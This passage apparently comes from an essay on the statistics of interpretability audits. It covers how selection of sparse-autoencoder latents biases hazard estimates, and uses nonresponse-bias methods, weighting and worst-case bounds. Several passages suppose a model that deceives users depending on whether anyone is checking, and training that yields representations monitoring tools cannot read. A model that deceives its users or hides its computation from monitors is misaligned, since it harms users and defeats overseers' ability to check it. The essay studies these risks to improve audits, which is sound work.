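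The type of missingness therefore depends on the auditor's records as well as on the model. If the auditor in the MAR example lost the activity counts, the same selection would become MNAR.

It can also differ from one step of an audit to the next, since

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(tried | X, Y) × P(explained | tried, X, Y).

Drawing features at random gives each one the same chance of being examined, but it does not affect which of the examined features are understood. If the hypothetical audit drew its 100,000 latents at random, the 900,000 it did not try would differ from them only by chance. The 40,000 latents that the explainer failed to explain could still differ in any way from the 60,000 it explained.

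### Why the results cannot show which type applies

Assume that those 100,000 latents all have the same recorded properties. The auditors' results are compatible with both of these possibilities, among many others:

| | If MAR | If MNAR |
|---|---|---|
| Explained, hazardous | 12 | 12 |
| Explained, harmless | 59,988 | 59,988 |
| Not explained, hazardous | 8 | 48 |
| Not explained, harmless | 39,992 | 39,952 |
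| Share of hazardous latents explained | 60% | 20% |
| Share of harmless latents explained | 60% | 60% |

The auditors know the first two rows and the total of 40,000 failures, but these are the same in both columns. They would need the third row to tell the columns apart.

The general argument has the same form. By Bayes' rule, MAR holds among units with the same recorded properties exactly when

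P(Y = 1 | R = 1, X) = P(Y = 1 | R = 0, X).

The left side is the rate among examined latents, and the right side is the rate among unexamined latents, which the auditors don't know. Assuming the two rates are equal gives a missing-at-random (MAR) account of the audit, but assuming any other value for the unexamined rate gives a missing-not-at-random (MNAR) account that fits the results equally well. Explaining more latents by the same procedure would only measure the examined rate more precisely.

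Auditors can sometimes rule out MCAR. For example, if the explained features are much more active than the unexplained ones, selection depended on activity or on something related to it. Recording more properties also makes MAR more believable, because it leaves fewer unrecorded ways for hazard to influence selection. But to choose between MAR and MNAR, auditors need hazard judgements for some of the unexamined features or knowledge of how the selection works.

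### Concepts too rare to get a latent

Selection begins while the SAE is training. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They report a systematic relationship between how frequent a concept is and how many latents an SAE needs before it has one for that concept. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) note in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the concepts tested included chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

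The training objective explains why frequency matters. Take a feature that is active at strength f on a fraction p of tokens, and whose direction doesn't overlap with the others. Without a latent for it, the SAE has a squared error of f² on each of those tokens. With a latent that reproduces it perfectly, the SAE pays a sparsity penalty of λf instead, where λ sets how heavily training penalises activity. The average saving per token is

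p × (f² − λf).

An SAE with N latents does best by using them for the N features that most reduce its training loss. If the features are about equally strong, those are the N most common. If frequency is also inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words, reaching features half as common would take twice as many latents.

Real SAEs don't use their latents this efficiently. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some dead latents may work properly but represent very rare features, since a feature active on one token in 100 million has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

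An auditor can count how often each latent in the dictionary is active, so choosing latents by activity is compatible with MAR. But a feature without a latent has no count, and rarity is plausibly related to hazard. A mechanism with an unusual trigger would hardly ever be active on ordinary text, so learning it would do very little to reduce the training loss of an SAE trained on that text. This doesn't apply to every hazard, since Templeton and colleagues found latents for sycophancy, which a model could show in any conversation.

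High activity can be a problem at a later step, when features are interpreted. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a dictionary of 2,048 latents for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They gave a judge model four stretches of protein on which a latent was active and one "intruder" on which it was not, and asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and a latent passed if the judge succeeded at least half the time. In an early sample of highly active latents, almost none were clearly interpretable. Jedryszek and Crook then tested 141 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activity, and 17 passed.

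Rare features could therefore fail to get a latent, and very active latents could fail to get an explanation. The second effect may be much weaker in language models, because very active latents are probably more common in the protein model. The Boltz-1 SAE keeps 256 of its 2,048 latents active at once, or one in eight, whereas fewer than 300 of a million or more were active on a typical token in Claude 3 Sonnet. Jedryszek and Crook also excluded any latent that was active in fewer than 10 proteins, so the judge did not evaluate the rarest ones.

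### Structure that SAEs fail to reconstruct

Some of a model's internal structure may be missing from the dictionary because of its form, however common it is. Engels and colleagues looked for this in the reconstruction errors of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the linear map B that best predicts the error from the original activation vector x, which splits the error in two:

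error = Bx + remainder.

Bx is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. The linear map accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, larger SAEs of the same sparsity had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. The features that a larger SAE gains therefore seem to come from the linear error. If the trend continues, increasing the dictionary size will not remove the nonlinear error.

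Engels and colleagues then tested whether the nonlinear error is made of ordinary features the SAE has not yet learned. One test used the error vector's squared length. If a vector is a sum of features at right angles, each either off or on at a fixed strength sᵢ, its squared length is the sum of sᵢ² over the features that are on. A linear readout of x can compute that sum by giving each feature's direction a weight of sᵢ. The squared length of an error made of such features should therefore be linearly predictable from x. The squared length of the linear error was largely predictable this way, but the prediction was notably worse for the nonlinear error.

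They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower on automatic interpretability, averaged over 1,000 random latents from each SAE. The difference is modest, so the nonlinear error is evidently at least partly interpretable. It also affects the model's predictions, since each part of the error raised prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

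When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents, the total error fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear part of the error hardly changed.

Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error there. The missing structure is therefore concentrated in particular passages, which makes it implausible that it is missing completely at random (MCAR). Auditors can record the size of the error on every token even if they can't interpret it. They could then compare the error on transcripts in which a model deceives someone with the error on ordinary transcripts of similar length and style. A much larger error on the deceptive transcripts would suggest that the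 dictionary is missing something relevant. Engels and colleagues used general text, so their results don't show whether hazardous computation is more likely to take a form that SAEs miss.

### Latents that resist explanation

When a latent fails its test, either the latent has no clear meaning or the explainer has described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separated these two causes by testing latents without descriptions. They used passages of text in the intruder test, which Jedryszek and Crook later adapted, and took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average. Their success rate was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

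That leaves about half the latents between 30% and 80%, so the number that count as understood depends largely on the threshold. The Boltz-1 results show the same effect. With a pass mark of 50%, 17 of the 141 latents (12%) were interpretable. When the same judge only had to do significantly better than chance, 61 (43%) were.

Some of the spread in scores that Paulo and Belrose found is noise, because they saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most latents. If a latent's true score is 65%, the standard error after 10 sets is about 15 percentage points. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, which were based on more sets, put the latents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.85), so most of the differences between latents are probably real.

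The tools can also make easy latents look difficult. Jedryszek and Crook first limited the judge's answers to 16 tokens, and it scored 17% on 20 control cases with known answers. When they raised the limit to 512 tokens, it scored 97%. An auditor who kept the first limit would have filed these easy cases under "no usable explanation".

Activation strength matters for latents, as it does for neurons. Paulo and Belrose found that the passages that activated a latent most weakly were the hardest to tell from intruders. A description based on the strongest activations may therefore be least reliable for the weak ones, which an auditor is also less likely to check.

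Context can also make features hard to understand. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun. If latents worked like a checklist of properties, adding "yellow" would have left the shovel latents on and switched on some others. The share of latents switched off rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model.

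In the middle layers, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, so the model may already have used the information they carried. An audit of a single layer would not detect this earlier activity.

Bolik and colleagues also scored descriptions of the lost latents. These typically scored slightly lower than descriptions of the latents that stayed on. They call this weak evidence that automatic explanations capture the lost latents less well, and suggest that one reason is that these latents take part in more context-dependent computations. If so, automatic explanations would work better for latents that respond to the same thing everywhere. A mechanism for deceiving users might well depend on context, such as who is asking and whether anyone is checking. But this is a guess, the evidence about context is weak, and none of these experiments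 compared the hazard rates of well-explained and badly explained latents.

### What auditors choose to look at

Auditors' choices partly determine which features are examined. *White-Box Interpretability*, a web summary of the methods Anthropic used to inspect Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, at one point during post-training. These choices exclude features in other layers and any that formed later in training.

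Anthropic then used gradient attribution to find causally important latents. In its simplest form, this method takes a measure m of the model's output, such as the log-probability of a harmful action, and scores a latent with activation a as

attribution ≈ a × ∂m/∂a.

This is a first-order estimate of how much switching off the latent would reduce m. It takes little enough compute to calculate for a whole dictionary, but it can miss mechanisms that have backups. Suppose two latents are both active at strength 2, and m is the smaller of 1 and their sum. A small change to either latent leaves m at 1, so both get an attribution of zero, even though switching off both would reduce m to zero. An auditor who examined only latents with high attributions would miss the pair.

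Auditors can also select latents directly by their reported labels, such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor". However, Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A latent for knowing about lies may be active whenever the model processes a crime novel. Another option is to pick the latents whose activity changed most during a stage of training. This suits an auditor studying the effects of that stage, but it misses any hazard that was already there.

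Choosing latents strictly by a recorded score satisfies missing at random (MAR). If the auditors score every latent and examine the top 1,000, the score alone decides which latents they examine, however closely it is related to hazard. But they then have no examined latents with low scores to compare with the ones they skipped. In practice, people also follow hunches that they don't write down. If those hunches are any good, hazardous latents are more likely to be examined than harmless ones with the same records, which is missing not at random (MNAR). The hazard rate among the examined latents would then overestimate the rate in the whole dictionary. That errs on the side of caution, but it does little to support a claim that no other hazardous latents exist.

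Even a sensible filter can remove latents worth examining. To save money, Jedryszek and Crook tried testing only latents that reappeared when they retrained the SAE from other starting points. This cut the number of evaluations per interpretable latent by a factor of 4.4, but it also discarded four of the five latents that passed the test and marked functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc. The filter kept six of the seven latents that tracked an amino acid broadly, but only three of the ten that responded to an amino acid in specific contexts. An auditor looking for a mechanism with a narrow trigger should be wary of such a filter, though the evidence comes from 17 latents in a protein model.

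Auditors' choices can matter even more when they look for circuits. Mahale (*Explanation Multiplicity*, 2026) studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A circuit here is a set of connections chosen from the model's 32,491. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, including how to switch off a connection and how to measure the effect, using only options from published implementations.

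This gave 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of these circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. At that rate, two circuits of 200 connections each would share about 15, compared with about one if both were random.

Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread, as a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two random analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

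Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, the part of the statement about layers still differed 27% of the time. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed more often, 38% of the time, so the analyses carry information about the model. Mahale studied one task in one small, old model, so the disagreement could be larger or smaller in a modern one.

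The 8,279 combinations that produced no circuit are also missing data. Almost every analysis produced a circuit under one measure of the effect, but 78% produced none under another. An auditor who fixes the settings in advance and publishes them has at least recorded what the selection depended on. If the auditor instead tries several defensible analyses and publishes the most reassuring one, the selection depends on the result itself, which is a clear case of data missing not at random (MNAR).

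### Which mechanisms depend on hazard

The auditors' choices have the clearest link to hazard, because auditors who select units by label or relevance are trying to find hazardous ones. Rarity is plausibly linked to hazard, at least for mechanisms that activate only on an unusual trigger. A link between hazard and a feature's form or ease of explanation is only suspected. SAEs miss some kinds of structure and explainers fail on some kinds of latent, but it is not known whether hazardous features are more often of those kinds. Training could also create a link directly, because penalising a model for content that a monitoring tool detects might favour versions of the model that represent the content in ways the tool cannot read.

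Looking for hazards makes hazardous units more likely to be examined, while the other mechanisms, if they depend on hazard at all, probably make them less likely to be. Suppose that in the invented audit, the auditors chose latents by label and were three times as likely to try a hazardous latent as an average one, but the explainer was only a third as likely to succeed on it. The two effects would cancel, so the examined rate of 0.02% would be correct for the whole dictionary even though both steps were MNAR, and the dictionary would hold 200 hazardous latents. If the explainer were instead only a tenth as likely to succeed, the same 12 findings would imply about 667 hazardous latents.

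## When can the examined features stand in for the rest?

The examined features can stand in for the rest if they were chosen at random. If people or tools selected them in some other way, auditors can sometimes correct for the selection afterwards, but the correction depends on an assumption about how the selection worked.

### What a random draw guarantees

An auditor takes a probability sample by listing every unit in the frame and picking some with a random number generator, so that each unit has a known chance of selection. The auditor can then calculate a confidence interval for the true rate. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in at least 95% of the samples the generator might have drawn.

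The probability in that guarantee comes entirely from the random number generator that picks the sample, so the interval holds even if the units are skewed, correlated or full of near-duplicates. This suits model internals, because nobody has a reliable theory of what the unseen units are like. Precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of units it is drawn from, so a dictionary of 34 million latents needs about as large a sample as one of 1 million.

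Suppose the invented audit had drawn 60,000 latents at random from the dictionary of 1,000,000 and explained every one. If it found 12 hazardous latents, the estimated rate would be 0.02%, with a 95% interval from 0.010% to 0.035%. That interval corresponds to between about 100 and 350 hazardous latents in the whole dictionary.

But the auditors tried 100,000 latents and failed to explain 40,000 of them. Even if they drew all 100,000 at random, they can conclude only that about 600,000 latents in the dictionary are of a kind this explainer can explain, and that about 120 of those are hazardous, with an interval from about 62 to 210. The interval does not cover the other 400,000 or so, because the auditors have no hazard judgements for them.

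According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), inference from a probability sample assumes that everyone selected responds and that the sampling frame covers nearly all of the target population. An SAE audit usually doesn't meet either condition.

### A sampled claim about neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure is part of their argument that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed.

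Researchers judged a neuron by what it contributes to the model's output, whereas much earlier work looked only at what makes it fire. They used a readout called the J-lens to interpret the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream. The two methods can give different results. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron adds the name "John" in passages about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in passages about the John of the Bible's fourth Gospel. Its triggers mix computer security with scripture, and an automated description of them doesn't mention John.

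The 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons. It could mean that one neuron in a hundred always contributes two concepts and the others never do, or that every neuron does so one time in a hundred. In the first situation, an auditor could set the bad neurons aside, but in the second, every neuron's label would sometimes be wrong.

The precision of such a figure depends on the number of cases sampled. One double contribution in 100 randomly drawn cases would give a 95% interval from 0.03% to 5.4%, and 10 in 1,000 would narrow that to between 0.5% and 1.8%. Either interval would apply only to the neurons and texts that could have been sampled, not to attention layers or to kinds of prompts that nobody included.

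It also would not extend to other models, which was inneratom-ai's objection to Goodfire's sparsity figures. Testing more tokens on Goodfire's model would have made the figures more precise, but only for that model.

### Stating the estimand first

Statisticians call the exact quantity an estimate is aiming at the estimand. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that interpretability researchers should write theirs down before they calculate an interval. The method applies to experiments that intervene on a model, for example by switching components off or copying activations from one run into another. It defines the estimand as

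θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

Here X is an input, I is an intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. The researcher draws inputs from a stated distribution D and interventions from a stated distribution Π. If the experiment tests many candidate components, Π also includes how the researcher picks them, so the same setup covers an audit of randomly drawn latents.

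One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much the choice of Π matters. It used a small network that recognises handwritten digits and several simplified versions of it, some of which kept only 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of the retained units' values for their values on a different image, then checked whether the full and simplified networks still gave the same answer. The best simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things, so a report's "fidelity" score can't be interpreted without the swap rate. Dropping half the units at random still gave 95.4% agreement at the 10% rate, so a high score on that test is easy to get.

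Researchers also often check results as they arrive and stop when they seem good enough, which invalidates an ordinary interval. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest version is wider than an interval that requires the number of tests to be fixed in advance. After 5,000 tests, its margin is 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.9. Another version adapts to how much the scores vary, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

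Asiaee also applied the method to GPT-2 circuits for the task that Mahale studied, completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". A 13-head circuit restored an average of 97.2% of the behaviour, and 102 tests were enough to certify that the true average was at least 90%. A circuit with only three heads restored 96.4% and passed the same threshold after 110 tests. The score therefore barely changes when ten of the larger circuit's heads are missing. Asiaee says explicitly that the method makes the estimate of a chosen metric reliable but cannot establish that the metric captures the mechanism.

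### Following suspicions without losing the guarantee

A random sample can favor latents the auditor already suspects, as long as every latent has a known chance of selection above zero.

Asiaee's adaptive procedure draws most tests from the target distribution Π and a fraction α from wherever failures seem likely. It weights each result by its probability under Π divided by its probability of selection, which corrects for oversampling likely failures. Because every draw has at least a 1 − α chance of coming from Π, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α at 0.3, the largest possible weight is about 1.43.

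The same arithmetic works for latents. In a variant of the invented audit, the explainer never fails, and the auditors examine all of the 10,000 latents with the highest attribution scores plus 90,000 drawn at random from the other 990,000. A latent with a lower score has one chance in 11 of selection, so each one stands for 11. If the auditors find 8 hazardous latents in the high-scoring group and 4 in the rest, their estimate for the dictionary is

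8 × 1 + 4 × 11 = 52.

Treating all 100,000 latents alike would inflate the estimate to 120, because the auditors deliberately looked where hazards were common. The correct estimate is still rough, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 120, because there are only four findings and each counts 11 times.

Targeting doesn't always save effort. In one comparison on the digit network, Asiaee's adaptive sampler needed 131 tests to certify a high score that random sampling certified in 64. The adaptive sampler was more useful for finding failures, so an auditor looking for hazards may well accept the extra tests.

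Interpretability researchers more often select units without knowing each unit's chance of being chosen. In their companion study of safety applications, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a similarity search choose neurons based on their descriptions, their J-lens readouts and the passages that activated them most. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is useful evidence about those neurons, but the result can't be weighted to represent the neurons an agent passed over, because their chances of being chosen are unknown.

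### When nobody knows the chances

An explainer's failures raise the same difficulty even when the latents are drawn at random. Survey statisticians handle it by giving each person a response propensity, the chance that the person would answer a particular survey. A shorter questionnaire or a larger payment can change that chance. Similarly, a latent's propensity is its chance of getting a usable explanation if somebody tries, and it depends on the explainer model, the passages and the pass mark.

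If p is the propensity and y is the outcome, then

nonresponse bias ≈ covariance of p and y ÷ average of p.

The covariance is positive if units with high outcomes tend to respond more, negative if they tend to respond less, and zero if outcome and propensity have no linear relationship. For a yes-or-no outcome with true rate h, it equals h(1 − h) times the average propensity of hazardous latents minus that of harmless latents, with the subtraction done first.

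We can check the formula against the earlier example, in which the explainer succeeds on 60% of harmless latents and 20% of hazardous ones. Of the 100,000 latents the auditors tried, 60 are hazardous, so h is 0.0006. The covariance is 0.0006 × 0.9994 × (0.2 − 0.6), or about −0.00024. Dividing by the average propensity of 0.6 gives a bias of −0.0004. The auditors therefore report that 0.02% of latents are hazardous, when the true rate among those they tried is 0.06%.

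The average propensity is the response rate. It appears only in the denominator, so on its own it is a poor guide to the bias. *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter of the same National Research Council report, cites Groves and Peytcheva's 2008 compilation of 59 specialised studies, which found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measures of bias.

Two of the chapter's examples show that response rate is only loosely related to bias. A Pew Research Center survey with a 25% response rate and a more rigorous version with 50% gave statistically indistinguishable results in 77 of 84 comparisons. Belgium's health survey had a higher response rate, 61.4%, but its estimate of how many people were in poor health was 19% below that of a census with a 96.5% response rate. Bias can also differ between questions in the same survey. By the same reasoning, an audit that explains 60% of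 latents could estimate accurately how many concern French text but be badly wrong about how many concern deception.

Explaining more latents can make the estimate worse. Suppose a better explainer explains 90% of harmless latents but still only 20% of hazardous ones. The auditors now explain about 90,000 of the 100,000 latents they tried and find the same 12 hazardous ones. The hazardous share they report falls to 0.013%, further from the true 0.06%. The National Research Council warns of a similar effect in surveys, where a target for the response rate encourages interviewers to pursue the people most likely to answer.

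More effort can also lower quality. Fricker and Tourangeau, whom the chapter cites, studied two US household surveys and found that people less likely to respond gave worse data on some measures of quality. If this carries over to audits, hazard judgements may be less reliable for latents that were explained only after many attempts or with a lower pass mark, even though those latents count as examined.

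### Meng's identity

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact identity for the error in a sample average. It holds whether or not the sample was random, and it does not involve propensities because it describes the particular sample obtained.

Let R be 1 for each examined latent and 0 for the others, let Y be 1 for each hazardous latent and 0 for the others, and let f be the examined share of the dictionary. Because R is zero for every unexamined latent, the average of Y among the examined latents is the average of R × Y over the whole dictionary divided by f. The error is therefore

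error = (average of RY) ÷ f − average of Y
= (average of RY − f × average of Y) ÷ f
= covariance of R and Y ÷ f.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Call the correlation between R and Y ρ and the standard deviation of Y σ. The standard deviation of R, which is always 0 or 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The three factors are the strength of the selection (ρ), the ratio of unexamined to examined features, and how much the outcome varies. Under random sampling, ρ differs from zero only by chance and tends to shrink as the population grows. This may not be true when people or tools choose the features.

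In the invented audit, f is 0.06 and the examined rate is 0.02%. Suppose the true rate for the dictionary is 0.1%, so it holds 1,000 hazardous latents, and the auditors found 12 of them. The error is then −0.0008, √((1 − f)/f) is 3.96 and σ is 0.0316, so ρ is about −0.0064.

Most researchers would treat a correlation that small as zero. To see what it costs, compare the squared error with the variance of a random sample's estimate, which is approximately σ²/n. The two are equal when

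n = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²,

which here is about 1,600. The 60,000 examined latents therefore estimate the hazard rate no better than a random sample of 1,600 with a usable explanation for every latent. That sample would typically contain only one or two hazardous latents.

Meng's example was a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. The estimated correlation between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With a correlation that size, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

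A ρ of −0.0064 also makes the selection look weaker than it is, because hazardous latents are so rare. The auditors in the example examined 6% of all latents but only 1.2% of the hazardous ones. If they had examined none of the 1,000 hazardous latents, ρ would have been −0.0080, the most negative value possible with this coverage and hazard rate, and the actual value is already 80% of that. An auditor therefore shouldn't be reassured by a small ρ, or borrow a typical value from election surveys, where the outcome is close to an even split.

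Auditors cannot calculate ρ without knowing Y for the unexamined latents, so the identity is useful for showing how little selection it takes to make a large sample misleading.

### Reweighting by how often a latent is active

If selection depended on something the auditors recorded, they can correct for it. Suppose that they favoured active latents when choosing which ones to try, and that the explainer also did better on them. Sorting the dictionary into common and rare latents might give these invented figures:

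| Group | In the dictionary | Examined | Hazardous among examined | Weight | Estimated hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 200,000 | 50,000 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Rare | 800,000 | 10,000 | 7 | 80 | 560 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 12 | | 580 |

Each examined latent's weight is the number of latents in its group divided by the number examined in that group. An examined common latent stands for 4 latents, and an examined rare one stands for 80. From the 12 hazardous latents found, the estimated total in the dictionary of 60,000 is 200 without weights and 580 with them. The estimate nearly triples because rare latents make up 80% of the dictionary but only a sixth of the examined latents, and the examined rare latents are seven times as likely to be hazardous as the examined common ones.

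The correction makes the estimate less precise. Seven latents now account for 560 of the 580, and finding three more or fewer would move the total by 240. The standard error rises from about 58 without weights to about 210 with them. Auditors who plan to weight by activity should therefore examine many more rare latents.

The weighted estimate is approximately unbiased if the data are missing at random (MAR) given frequency, meaning that hazardous and harmless latents in the same group had the same chance of being examined. If the auditors were instead only half as likely to get a usable explanation for a rare hazardous latent as for a rare harmless one, the seven findings would represent about 1,120 hazardous latents, but the table would look the same. If the auditors doubt the MAR assumption, they need to work out how large such a difference would have to be to change their conclusion.

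Every group must also contain some examined latents. If the auditors had examined no rare latents, they could not calculate a weight for that group. Merging it with the common group would hide the gap and require assuming that the two have the same hazard rate. Real dictionaries have a gap like this because an explainer needs passages on which a latent is active. Dead latents, which made up most of Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, have no such passages.

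Frequency is a reasonable weighting variable. Peng, Garg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that as dictionaries grow, they recover features in order of prevalence in the training data. The theory predicts that larger SAEs will share many of a small SAE's features, and that SAEs trained on different data will share the features that are common in both datasets. These predictions held for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents trained on two large embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. If the same is true of chat models, a latent's frequency reflects something stable about the model and its data rather than an accident of one training run.

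Delisle and Tan's finding that many latents differ between two runs of the same size is harder to reconcile with this. The results could be compatible if the unshared latents are mostly the rare ones near the dictionary's limit, but that would need testing. The theory also implies that the weights stop working at that limit, because features too rare to have a latent belong to no group in the table, and counting the rare latents 80 times each does not represent them.

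The National Research Council cites one survey in which weighting corrected a bias and another in which it failed. In the 2005 National Household Education Survey, women were more likely than men to respond to questions on adult education, which could have biased the results, but weighting by sex fixed the problem. In the American Time Use Survey, people who volunteer were more likely to respond, so the survey overstated volunteering. Weighting by demographics could not remove this bias because volunteers were more likely to respond even within demographic groups.

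An audit resembles the education survey if activity, layer and other recorded properties explain which latents the auditors understood, but it resembles the time-use survey if something about hazardous latents makes them hard to explain. Adding weighting variables helps only if they are related to both hazard and selection. A variable related only to selection makes the weights more uneven without reducing the bias.

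### Checks for nonresponse bias

US government guidelines require an agency to analyse nonresponse bias when it expects fewer than 80% of the people it contacts to respond, or fewer than 70% to answer a particular question. The invented audit explained 60% of the latents it tried, so under the 80% threshold it would need such an analysis. The National Research Council describes five approaches to it, and most have some counterpart for model internals.

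| Check in a survey | Counterpart in an audit |
|---|---|
| Model who responds, using information in the frame | Predict which latents get a usable explanation from their layer, activity and other records |
| Compare weighted results with unweighted ones | Compare the 580 hazardous latents with the 200 |
| Compare respondents with outside population figures | Compare recorded properties with the whole dictionary; no outside census of features exists |
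| Use interviewers' observations of homes and neighbourhoods | Use the explainer's logs, such as failed attempts and near misses |
| Follow up a sample of nonrespondents | Spend more effort on a random sample of the latents that failed |

The first check is easier for auditors than for survey researchers, who may have little information about the people who don't answer the phone. An auditor can run the model on as much text as the budget allows and record the activity, attribution score and nearest neighbours of every latent in the dictionary, including those the explainer failed to explain.

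The third check is much weaker for an audit than for a survey. Survey researchers can compare their respondents with a separate census, although a federal study cautioned that differences may reflect how the two sources measured things. An auditor can compare the examined latents with the full dictionary and find that the examined ones are unusually active. But the dictionary comes from the same SAE, so the comparison cannot reveal what the SAE missed.

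The fourth check is to compare latents explained at the first attempt with those that needed several. It takes little work and seems underused. Survey researchers similarly compare people who agreed at once with people who first refused, assuming that reluctant respondents resemble nonrespondents. If the hazard rate were 0.01% among latents explained at the first attempt and 0.05% among those that needed several, auditors would have reason to suspect a still higher rate among the latents they failed to explain. The assumption that difficult successes resemble failures may be wrong, and survey researchers test it.

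Some researchers also calculate representativity indicators (R-indicators), which measure how much response propensities vary between groups. They can track these during a survey and direct interviewers to groups with low propensities. An auditor could do the same with groups defined by layer and activity to avoid ending up with 50,000 common latents and only 10,000 rare ones.

Running the checks early helps. *Non-Response Bias Analysis*, a task force report from the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences, advised the federal education statistics agency to compare respondents with nonrespondents before the main data collection, using variables that experts expect to be related to both responding and the outcomes of interest. If the bias looks unimportant, the agency should adjust the weights and continue. Otherwise, it must do a more detailed analysis. An audit could use a pilot of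 a few thousand latents for this purpose, but choosing the variables would be harder, because researchers know much less about which properties of a latent predict hazard than about which properties of a household predict schooling.

Of the five checks, only the follow-up can test the MAR assumption directly, because it collects hazard judgements for latents that failed the original procedure.

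## What follows if nothing is assumed about the unexamined features?

If the auditors assume nothing about the unexamined latents, the hazard rate among those latents could be anything from 0 to 100%. This still limits the rate for the whole dictionary, but only to a wide range, and any narrower range has to come from an assumption.

### The worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski worked out such limits for surveys in which some answers are missing. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, started from the identity used earlier for the invented audit, in which r is the examined share. The researcher knows every term except the rate among the unexamined. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible overall rate, and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

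r × (rate among examined) ≤ overall rate ≤ r × (rate among examined) + (1 − r).

The width of this interval is 1 − r, the share of features not examined, regardless of what the researcher found. The bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is valid without further information.

Manski applied these bounds to a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and found only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, the share of men with one is 21/106, or 20%. If all of them did, it is 63/106, or 59%. Assuming that the data are missing at random (MAR) would give 21/64, or 33%, but the data provide no evidence for that value over any other in the interval.

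Starting with 10,600 men and losing the same proportion would have left the interval just as wide. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, stresses that this uncertainty is fundamentally different from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

### The bounds for the invented audit

In the invented audit, the dictionary has 1,000,000 latents. The auditors explained 60,000 of them and found 12 that were hazardous. If they chose which latents to try in some arbitrary way, the other 940,000 could all be harmless or all be hazardous, so the hazardous share of the dictionary is between 0.0012% and 94.0012%.

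If the 100,000 latents are a random sample, the 40,000 failures are the only source of uncertainty besides sampling error. The share is then between 0.012%, if none of the failures count, and 40.012%, if all of them do. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 0.006% to 40.3%. Trying all 1,000,000 latents with the same success rate would remove the sampling error but leave the range 40 percentage points wide.

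The lower end of the range is informative because it comes from hazards the auditors found. The upper end can never fall below the unexamined share, so guaranteeing a hazard rate under 0.1% would require examining more than 99.9% of the latents. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that 2 to 4% of neuron poles are not yet understood. Even if that held for a whole model, an audit that found no hazards could show only that at most 2 to 4% of the poles are hazardous.

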